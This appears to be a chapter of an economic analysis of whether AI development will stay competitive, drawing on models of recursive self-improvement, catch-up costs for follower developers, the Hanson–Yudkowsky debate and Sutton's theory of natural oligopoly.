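These cases assume one jump in speed. If progress keeps accelerating, a follower on exactly the same path falls further behind in capability every month. With Chan and colleagues' central values, a leader with a four-month head start is ahead by a factor of 1.8 when the follower starts, about 3 after a year, and about 23 after 17 months.

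Copying works against a growing lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the gap G between leader and follower as changing at the rate ν − a − δG, where ν is the leader's research, a is the follower's own research, and δG is diffusion, which is larger when there is more to copy. The gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. For illustration, measure G in doublings and suppose that the leader makes two doublings a year, the follower makes one on its own, and δ is 1.5. The gap then settles at two-thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6. If both developers' research becomes four times as fast, the gap settles at a factor of 6.3. If copying also becomes four times as fast, it returns to a factor of 1.6.

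The gap between the leader and a follower shrinks if the follower's own research and its copying together outpace the leader. One common version of the claim is therefore too strong. *The three main doctrines* describes it as the belief that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow".

Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole countries in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same constant rate, one that starts twice as large as the other stays twice as large. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because AI and robots are building more AI and robots, the country that starts ahead can end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Tobias Sytsma has modelled a related economic feedback.

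*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, most clearly shows how much a short lag could matter. In it, a fictional American company keeps its strongest models for its own research, while a Chinese rival steals the weights of one and stays only months behind. At the height of the scenario, the company's AI makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in a week, so a two-month lag equals more than eight years of progress at the ordinary pace.

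### Hanson's many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a local explosion in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wants them to invest. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

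Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing and demonstrated them in 1968, but then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because effective tools need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users.

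Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's work lacked recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Unlike a computer mouse, an AI researcher that designs a better AI researcher makes its inventor much better at inventing.

The modern loop also gives Yudkowsky a reply to Hanson that was less obvious in 2008. If one company can run millions of artificial researchers, it may be able to make Hanson's thousands of small discoveries by itself, so its lead would not have to depend on a single great insight. It would still lack the variety of outside users who find out what a tool is good for, but that matters less for training algorithms, which a developer can test on its own computers.

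Hanson's other point, which has held up better, was that certain conditions widen or narrow the best competitor's lead. The lead widens when resources are unequal and when early wins help bring later ones. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards and when they depend on one another for supplies. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

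Automated research could change how secrets leak. Developers now lose secrets when staff leave to found or join a rival. AI researchers would not leave, but a thief who copied their weights would get the whole workforce at once.

### Experiments take chips and time

Adding researchers is of limited use if they have to wait for the same computers. Whitfill and Wu find that whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments. If it is below 1, each extra researcher adds less unless compute grows too. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

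They estimated σ from spending and staff numbers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible results. When they counted research compute directly, σ was 2.58, which would permit an explosion. When they counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could support, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

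The data cannot show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Ho and Whitfill tried a middle case in which σ is exactly 1, and it cut every estimate of *r* to about a third, well below the threshold.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument reply that better researchers could learn more from small experiments. Researchers can already use very small models to predict some results at large scale. Nobody knows how much small experiments can reveal, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

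Training time is another constraint. A frontier model can take three months or more to train, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. The developer would have to improve existing models between training runs or find ways to train much faster. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, though in one model that Chan and colleagues cite, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still produce an explosion.

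A compute bottleneck is good evidence against a very fast takeoff but much weaker evidence against concentration. If progress depends on experiments, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, who may or may not be the developer with the best model. A small team would then be unlikely to win with a brilliant algorithm, as people feared in 2008.

### What happens at the ceiling

Chan and colleagues point out that a self-improvement loop cannot accelerate forever, because *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The leader then slows down while the follower is still improving. Good, however, thought a ceiling on machine intelligence was unlikely.

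The calculation with the four-month head start shows how quickly the lead could vanish. Suppose software can improve by at most nine doublings. The leader reaches that limit after about 17 months, when it is 23 times ahead of its follower. Two months later it is only 7 or 8 times ahead, and two months after that the follower has caught up.

The advantage is therefore decisive only if the leader uses it in time. The leader might sabotage its rivals' research, buy up the supply of chips, or build weapons they couldn't defend against. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also warn that a rival that expected this might strike first.

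Other routes to power are slower. New materials need supply chains, and many discoveries need physical experiments that AI cannot speed up much. A lead of a few months might be enough to break into a rival's computers, but disarming a country with nuclear weapons is much harder, and a factor of 23 in software quality does not translate into any known military advantage.

### Using the leader's model to pass the leader

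Parker Whitfill objects that a follower could use the leader's self-improving AI to overtake it. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If a follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, it moves ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The simplest answer is for the leader not to sell GPT-8. It can keep the model for its own research and release a weaker one, models that are good only at narrow tasks, or products made with GPT-8's help. Or it can sell access but limit how much outsiders use the model, since running a research programme takes a lot of compute. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors cannot train on it.

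If the leader sells its best model, the follower moves toward the first row of the earlier table, where both speed up on the same day and the lag shrinks to a month. If the leader withholds it, the follower moves to the second or third row. This decision could determine whether the leader's advantage is 1.6 or 6.3.

Whitfill's example also makes the follower's job look easier than it would be. Access to GPT-8 would give the follower a very good researcher, but not the code, training data and experimental results that went into GPT-8, and it would still need chips to train GPT-9. The follower would probably catch up faster but not jump straight into the lead. Stolen weights would help it more, because it could then run as many copies as its chips allowed and build on the model directly.

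A developer that withholds its best model and sells only its second-best earns less to spend on compute, and it can lose customers to a rival that sells something better. Withholding suits a developer that has other sources of money or expects to benefit soon. It is hard to sustain when two developers are close in capability, because each gains customers by releasing first.

### What to expect before takeoff

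Different versions of the argument predict different things about the years before takeoff, and some predict very little that an outsider could see. In Yudkowsky's original version, the jump takes weeks or hours. Several developers could be closely matched until the day it starts, so close competition in 2025 and 2026 does not refute this version. A long period in which AI did more and more of the research without any sudden jump would count against it.

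In Bostrom's version, a short lag between the leader and its rivals makes a decisive advantage less likely only if takeoff is long compared with that lag. A four-month lag is much more reassuring if takeoff lasts five years than if it lasts five months.

Eth and Davidson's loop, as Chan and colleagues develop it, should leave more evidence. AI would first do a growing share of research, and software progress would then speed up by more than growth in staff and compute can explain. If AI came to do nearly all the research and the pace stayed the same, that would suggest that *r* is not above 1 or that something else is holding progress back. Extrapolating recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively project that AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, but they judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

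This version does not require followers to fall more months behind the leader, either before takeoff or during it. Its sign would be a gap in capability that widens while the lag in months stays the same. *AI 2027* adds that the leader would keep its best models to itself for longer, in which case comparisons of released models would understate its lead.

Hanson argues that research tools would spread as other tools have. Speed-ups would reach several developers at about the same time, and the lead would pass from one to another. A developer that worked alone would lose more from missing other people's ideas than it gained from secrecy.

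## The case that AI stays competitive

By August 2025 the lead in AI was passing from one developer to another, much as Hanson's view predicts. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, welcomed this in a post on X, reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, because they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar benchmark scores, their developers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths, such as coding or mathematics.

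Sacks counted five large American companies at the frontier and expected open models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. But he allowed that the market might still shrink to a few firms once the investment boom ended. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's post on Marginal Revolution under the title *David Sacks is correct*, and added that GPT-5, though pleasing, did not support the more extreme scenarios, "quite the contrary".

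The lead among AI companies has changed hands often. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, counted 14 changes among four companies in the year to about March 2026. Globaia, a website that follows Epoch AI's capabilities index, counts only 12 since March 2023, so the number depends heavily on the leaderboard. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. OpenAI's 2-point lead over Anthropic is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, a competition law analysis from the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly concludes that lasting market power is still hard to find after several years of investment and investigation.

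### Why following is cheap

Goldstein and Salib explain why the market might stay as Sacks described it. They accept that only three or four developers compete at the frontier, and that getting there takes an enormous training run. But they argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for work that its newest model can do and no open-weight model can, and followers keep catching up. They already have for many everyday tasks. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer compared using frontier AI for such tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less.

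Goldstein and Salib's argument that following the leader is cheap rests partly on the power law that links training compute to a model's error. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for illustration, that cut is about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. A follower that uses a tenth of the leader's compute therefore gets a model that is only somewhat worse. On the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A tenfold difference in compute is worth about 0.39 on that scale, a little over a third of the gap between the two models.

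Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company that scales up exponentially faster than its rivals will eventually have little advantage.

Whether weaker models are converging on the best depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that benchmark accuracy has a ceiling, so scores must eventually bunch together, while METR's time horizon has no ceiling in theory. A 5-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a constant 5-point gap between two models could mean time horizons of one and two hours at one point, and one and two months later. Similar benchmark scores, the first item on Sacks's list, are therefore weak evidence of convergence when the tests have become easy. The index is better evidence because it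 combines easy and hard tests.

Catching up with the leading developers also gets cheaper over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. They compare this to railways: if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a competitor could have built a second line a few years after the first at a much lower cost and competed on price.

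### What a follower pays

Goldstein and Salib also cite an Epoch AI estimate, from 2024, that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. Together the two estimates give the price of following. A follower that is *L* months behind has to match the model that the leader trained *L* months ago. That model cost the leader 2^(−L/8) of what it spends now, and the compute needed to match it has since fallen by the same factor. The follower's share of the leader's current bill is therefore

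2^(−L/8) × 2^(−L/8) = 2^(−L/4)

This is a half at four months, a quarter at eight and an eighth at twelve.

Newer estimates make following look cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 49% a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Each year of lag divides the follower's share by the product of the three annual factors. With tenfold efficiency gains, that is 3.5 × 1.49 × 10, or about 52.

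| Lag | 2024 estimates | Newer, efficiency 2× a year | Newer, efficiency 10× a year | Newer, efficiency 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| 4 months | 50% | 46% | 27% | 16% |
| 8 months | 25% | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

Following the leader closely is much more expensive than following at a distance. With tenfold efficiency gains, a developer that cuts its lag from twelve months to eight raises its costs from 2% to 7% of the leader's. Cutting the lag to four months costs 27%, and catching up entirely costs as much as the leader spends. Goldstein and Salib's description of following as "cheap" therefore fits the longer lags, in the bottom half of the table.

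The same column implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about seven months behind. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, though the match is partly luck because the efficiency figure is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can fully make up for the shortfall, even by copying. A seven-month lag is compatible with both that view and Goldstein and Salib's, because a follower that cannot reach the frontier can still be close enough to limit what the leader charges.

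Even if a follower can stay four months behind by spending a constant share of what the leader spends, it has to increase its spending by a factor of 3.5 every year, as the leader does. With a fixed budget and tenfold efficiency gains, it would fall nearly four months further behind each year. The railway comparison leaves out this growth in spending. The old line does get cheaper to copy, but the leader is already building a longer and more expensive one.

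Training costs may have grown more slowly than 3.5-fold a year. In *Old/New*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's data rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, roughly doubling each year. At that rate, a developer four months behind would pay 32% of the leader's bill instead of 27%.

The efficiency estimate matters more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute later developers need to reproduce a given capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could beat them easily.

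Small followers may also gain less from new algorithms than the leader does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two changes whose compute savings grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, which needed about 6 times less compute than the older design in tiny experiments and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. This is a serious problem for a university laboratory, but it matters less to a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, which still trains at a scale where the savings are large.

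Small developers can also make discoveries themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

### DeepSeek's five million dollars

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in late 2024, is Goldstein and Salib's main example of fast following. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, which V3 clearly outperformed. Goldstein and Salib say in one passage that V3 came a year after GPT-4, but the gap was about 21 months.

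A cost that halves every eight months falls from $100 million to about $16 million in 21 months, and V3 cost far less than that. But Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, which the same trend would reduce to $6.5 million. V3 cost slightly less than this lower figure, and was also a better model than GPT-4.

DeepSeek's figure covers the final training run. SemiAnalysis objected that it leaves out the research that taught DeepSeek how to train such a model so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib agree, but reply that OpenAI's published figures leave out research too. They add that now that DeepSeek has done its research, anyone can build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million.

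Research probably costs much more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the share was 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If DeepSeek resembled these companies, $5 million of final training would imply total compute spending of $22 million to $52 million. Epoch AI found that staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, so adding researchers' pay would bring the total for V3 to between $30 million and $100 million. This estimate is rough because a year's research serves more than one model.

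OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, so even $100 million would have been about 2% of that. The objection therefore raises the estimated cost of entry several times over, but it doesn't refute the claim that following the leader is cheap.

Goldstein and Salib's second reply is less convincing. A company that repeats DeepSeek's recipe gets a 2024-level model. To be four or eight months behind the frontier of 2026, it needs a recipe that a closed developer has probably not published. If followers could learn from the frontier and skip most of the research, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. With only three companies the evidence is thin, but so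 far it does not show that followers can skip most of the research.

### Products that differ

Customers' tastes in models differ, and Goldstein and Salib argue that no single firm can therefore serve the whole market, even if one firm would be cheaper. The arithmetic leaves out these differences because it treats models as interchangeable, like electricity from different power stations.

There is some evidence that developers specialise. Ho and colleagues predicted each model's benchmark results from its overall capability and looked for systematic errors. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's showed roughly the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence, but Anthropic's strength in coding persisted. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's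 Claude Fable 5.1 still led in software engineering, by 167 points to 164.

A 3-point advantage is only two or three months of progress, so a rival that concentrated on code could presumably close it. A large developer could also sell several specialised models itself. Differences between products keep several firms in business only if it is hard for one firm to offer every kind of product. A model's personality may be easier to imitate than its skill at long programming tasks, which depends on the training environments its developer has built.

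### Huge revenues and thin margins

Goldstein and Salib use a scenario for 2045 to illustrate where competition might lead. They call it plausible but only one of many. In it, the world economy grows by 10% a year for twenty years and reaches $672 trillion. (Starting from the $110 trillion they give for today, it would reach about $740 trillion.) Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each. But rivals and followers force them to charge little more than the cost of running their models, so their profit margin is around 1%, like that of an American grocery chain.

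Each company would then earn $100 billion a year. Only the most profitable technology firms earn that much today, but in 2045 it would be about 0.015% of world output. Most of the gain would go to the people and businesses that use AI, and investors would get poor returns. Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might fall as a result. They acknowledge that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chip maker, could take the gains instead.

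The scenario of 1% margins, like a grocer's, fits badly with their point that product differences help several firms survive. Those differences help because a firm can charge more before it loses customers who prefer its model, which raises its margin above a grocer's. Margins would fall to 1% only if most customers regarded the models as much the same.

It also leaves little money for new models. If the 1% is what remains after running costs, $100 billion a year has to cover all of a company's research and training. If the cost of a $1 billion training run grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would exceed $100 billion within four years. The scenario can last until 2045 only if that growth stops early, or if the 1% is what remains after research as well, which would require prices well above running costs.

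Goldstein and Salib address this problem by drawing on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Their theory implies that innovation is greatest when firms face real competition but can still profit from success. On this view, a frontier developer earns high profits for a few months until followers compete them away, and then it has to innovate again. A developer with a four-month lead recoups a $1 billion training programme if it earns $250 million a month above running costs. If followers arrive after two months, it needs $500 million a month. Fast following keeps prices down, but if followers arrive too quickly, developers lose the incentive to build frontier models.

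This version is more believable than the grocery-store one, but it involves less competition. Goldstein and Salib describe a frontier "dominated by roughly four firms" and suggest this may be close to ideal.

### What leapfrogging can show about takeoff

Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". The leapfrogging is therefore good evidence that no rapid takeoff had begun by August 2025, but much weaker evidence against a later one, such as the sudden jump Yudkowsky predicted.

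Suppose someone gives a future takeoff a 20% chance and thinks the leapfrogging in 2025 was equally likely whether or not a takeoff is coming. Seeing the leapfrogging should leave their estimate at 20%. If they think a coming takeoff made leapfrogging half as likely, because AI's help with research should already have started to separate the leader from the rest, their estimate should fall to about 11%. Sacks's evidence therefore counts against theories in which the lead widens gradually, but hardly at all against theories with a sharp threshold.

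Naam observes that no company has shown it can turn a lead in capability, market share or use into faster progress. This is more relevant than Sacks's point because it concerns the feedback itself, whereas Sacks looked only at the resulting ranking. But it describes conditions in early 2026, which may not last. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that companies' gains from using their own best models for research were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing". It expected this to change within a few years, and thought the gap in capability might then grow even if the gap in compute did not.

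Goldstein and Salib do not discuss recursive self-improvement. The omission is reasonable in a reply to scholars who see AI as a natural monopoly, but they also expect fast following to continue "indefinitely". That forecast, like their arithmetic, depends on new algorithms spreading rather than staying secret, or on followers finding equally good ones at about the same time.

If a leader's artificial researchers made its training ten times as efficient and the leader kept the method to itself, every share in the table would be ten times as high for a follower trying to match the resulting model. With ordinary efficiency gains of tenfold a year, matching the model eight months later would cost 72% of the leader's bill instead of 7%, and matching it four months later would cost more than two and a half times the leader's bill.

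Faster efficiency gains would not necessarily make the argument hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a takeoff that requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research it gets from each unit of compute. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli measures those gains with the same kind of estimates that suggest following the leading developers is cheap. The faster the compute needed for a given capability falls, the stronger Goldstein and Salib's case is today, but the more likely automated research is to create conditions their essay does not cover.

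## The case for a lasting group of a few firms

Even in the competitive market that Goldstein and Salib describe, only about four developers work at the frontier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects the number to stay that small. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared AI to cloud computing and predicted "three, maybe four" players.

Amodei argues that Facebook became a monopoly through network effects, whereas cloud computing has few suppliers because entry is expensive. An entrant with $100 billion would also have to bet that it could learn everything the existing companies know how to do, and its entry would lower the profit margins that made the industry attractive. Amodei expects the survivors to reach what economists call a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm decides how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the price. With only a few firms,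 the price stays above running costs.

Under Bertrand competition, by contrast, firms have nothing left to pay for training. The Cournot model fits better when firms must commit to chips and data centres well in advance, because they cannot suddenly serve all of a rival's customers. If developers have idle chips, a price war becomes more likely.

The comparison with cloud computing supports the claim that there will be only a few firms better than the claim that the group will last. Moving a company's data and software to another cloud is slow and expensive, but many applications can switch models with little work. Amodei also has an interest in the forecast. Anthropic's investors want profits, and he told Patel, "All my lawyers never want me to say the word 'monopoly'".

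People who expect the industry to have only a few leading firms do not necessarily welcome it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports Amodei's unease at how suddenly a few AI companies have gained so much power, and Amodei told Patel that he doubts three or four companies with similar models would keep one another in check. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also predicts that the industry will become less competitive, arguing that the supply chain and the belief that bigger models are better favour established technology companies.

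### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

The economist John Sutton developed the theory that best supports this position. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) distinguished two ways products can differ. When products appeal to different tastes, a growing market has room for more and more firms. When they differ in quality, so that everyone would choose the same one at equal prices, there may be a limit to the number of firms, however large the market and however low the fixed costs.

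That maximum exists if the cost of making one more unit rises only slowly with quality. Competition among the firms with the best few products then pushes prices so low that nobody would buy a worse product, even at cost. One firm could cut its price enough to drive out all the others, but it generally does not, because it earns more by charging a higher price to customers who will pay for quality.

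The 1983 model took each product's quality as given. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) connected the idea to advertising and research, and Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) made it a general theory of concentration. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Some are exogenous, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend on them to win customers. In a larger market, better quality wins more revenue, so every firm spends more on it and the cost of competing rises.

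Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI whatever the price, and N identical developers engage in Cournot competition. Each earns S/N² before paying its up-front costs. If entry costs a fixed amount F, developers enter until S/N² = F, which gives N = √(S/F). A market four times as large then holds twice as many developers.

Now let developers choose their quality. Customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar, and raising quality by 1% raises F by β%. A developer increases its spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar of extra profit, which happens when βF = 2S(N−1)²/N³. Entry still continues until F = S/N². Combining the two conditions gives

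2(N−1)² = βN

The size of the market, S, has dropped out. If β is 4.5, there are four developers in a market of any size.

| Customers' total spending | Developers if entry costs a fixed $1 billion | Developers if they compete on quality | Each developer's spending on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $64 billion | 8 | 4 | $4 billion |
| $256 billion | 16 | 4 | $16 billion |

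Goldstein and Salib answered the natural monopoly argument by pointing out that a training cost of $1 billion is small relative to the demand for AI. Sutton's theory suggests that this cost will not stay small, because developers will spend more on training as demand grows.

The number four comes from the choice of β. The market would have room for two developers if β were 1 and eight if β were about 12, so more steeply diminishing returns to training (a higher β) leave room for more firms. If customers valued a model in inverse proportion to its error rate, and error fell with compute to the power of 0.05, β would be 20 and the market would hold about twelve developers. Customers may value improvement more than that, since a slightly more reliable agent can finish a much longer task.

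Sutton's theory sets a minimum level of concentration. It gives a reason why the market will not split among dozens of frontier developers, but ruling out monopoly requires a different argument, such as Amodei's point about network effects. The theory also concerns how many firms there are, not which ones, so the market could have four leading developers for twenty years even if all of the original four were replaced.

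### Newspapers and restaurants

Other industries mostly behave as Sutton predicted. Sutton studied European food processing, where advertising is the main endogenous cost, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000). In British manufacturing, Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated, except in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* found a similar contrast in Chile, where supermarkets stayed concentrated in large markets but shops with less need to advertise did not. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found support for most of the theory's predictions.

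*Product Quality and Market Size*, which compares restaurants and newspapers across American cities, is the most useful of these studies for AI. A restaurant pays for quality mainly with each meal, through ingredients and labour. Larger cities have restaurants of more varied quality, each with a small share of the market. For a newspaper, the cost of reporters doesn't depend on how many copies it sells. Average newspaper quality rises with city size, and such a market can stay concentrated as it grows.

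A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, just as a newspaper pays once to report a story. Since late 2024, developers have also improved answers by letting models reason for longer. They pay for this with every answer, as a restaurant pays for quality with every meal. A developer with a weaker model can offer longer reasoning at a higher price, or quick answers at a very low one. Sutton's theory therefore predicts a weaker limit on the number of developers as more of a model's quality comes from the compute used to run it.

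### What fits and what does not

The recent history of the frontier fits the theory fairly well. According to Korinek and Vipra, the four developers with the highest-rated models in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib name the same four in 2026, with some doubt about xAI. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and OpenAI alone took in over $13 billion in 2025. If the entry cost had stayed fixed, a fourfold increase in the market should have made room for about twice as many developers at the frontier, but training budgets grew instead.

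But they grew faster than the theory requires. In the table, each developer spends a quarter of its revenue on quality. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model earns $2 billion in profit, but the company is already spending $10 billion on its successor, two and a half times its revenue. Such a budget makes sense only if the developer expects a far larger market soon.

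Patel objected that a company that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months and then lose its margins. Amodei replied that training budgets must eventually level off, because compute is tripling each year while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10–20% a year. Level budgets would end the losses but might not bring large profits. In the table, developers spend their whole margin on quality even if the market has stopped growing, and they keep a profit only if something other than the cost of training deters newcomers.

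Amodei's example also has a gross margin of 75%, while three Cournot competitors in the simple model would have a margin of 33%. Amodei could explain the difference by saying that models differ in style and strengths more than clouds do. But differences in taste let more firms into a growing market, so this explanation weakens the case for only three or four developers.

Free open-weight models fit the theory worst. In the 1983 model, nobody buys an inferior product even when it is priced at cost, yet many customers run open-weight models that are months behind the frontier. Sutton's firms also have to recover their spending from the people who buy the product. Meta did not have to, because it earned its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra add that the first Llama was clearly behind the frontier, so giving it away was Meta's only way to matter in the market. The theory therefore applies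 better to developers selling the most capable models than to AI developers in general.

### Whether a few firms innovate more

Goldstein and Salib attribute their "sweet spot" for innovation between monopoly and intense competition to Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, but that model has no sweet spot. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which Howitt co-wrote, lists the model among the theories in which more competition slows growth by reducing the profits that reward invention. Faster imitation slows growth in the same way, so the model fits poorly with an argument that welcomes fast followers.

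In the 2005 paper's model, innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. Stronger competition cuts the profits of level firms, which gives each more reason to innovate and pull ahead. But it also reduces what a firm that is behind would gain by catching up, so that firm does less research. The first effect dominates when competition is weak, because industries then spend most of their time with the firms level. As competition becomes strong, they spend most of their time with a leader and a laggard, and the second effect dominates, so innovation first rises with competition and then falls, in an inverted U.

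Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins averaged about 5% of sales after subtracting the cost of capital. If the measures are roughly comparable, the 1% margins in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 are in the range where more competition means less innovation.

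The evidence for the curve is mixed. Hashmi (2013), in a paper also called *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Gelman, in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data and found the inverted U again, but only by assuming the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also doubts that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

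Even if the curve is real, it cannot show that four AI developers are better than three or eight, because the model always has two firms and defines competition as how little they collude on price. The leader in the model does no research, because whenever it advances a step, the laggard automatically copies its previous one. Leading AI developers, by contrast, spend billions on research. The model's curve also peaks at a higher level of competition in industries where firms are closely matched and copying is easy. AI looks like such an industry, so its best level of competition may be higher than average. The model further predicts that stronger competition widens the average technology gap between leaders and followers, and the British data support this.

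### What could break the group up

Automated research could end the oligopoly by pushing the market toward either competition or monopoly. Amodei told Patel that if AI models learn to build other models, the ability could spread through the whole economy until there is "no moat around anything at all". If the leader instead kept its automated researchers to itself, it could become the only firm left. Even without such secrecy, only two developers would remain in the simple model if automation weakened diminishing returns until 1% more quality cost only 1% more (β = 1).

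A loss of financing would hurt some members of the group more than others. In Amodei's example, the developer loses $7 billion in the year it trains its next model, and investors have to cover the loss. If they stopped, Google could pay for training out of its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to cut back. If every developer cut its budget by the same proportion, all four could survive, but progress would be slower.

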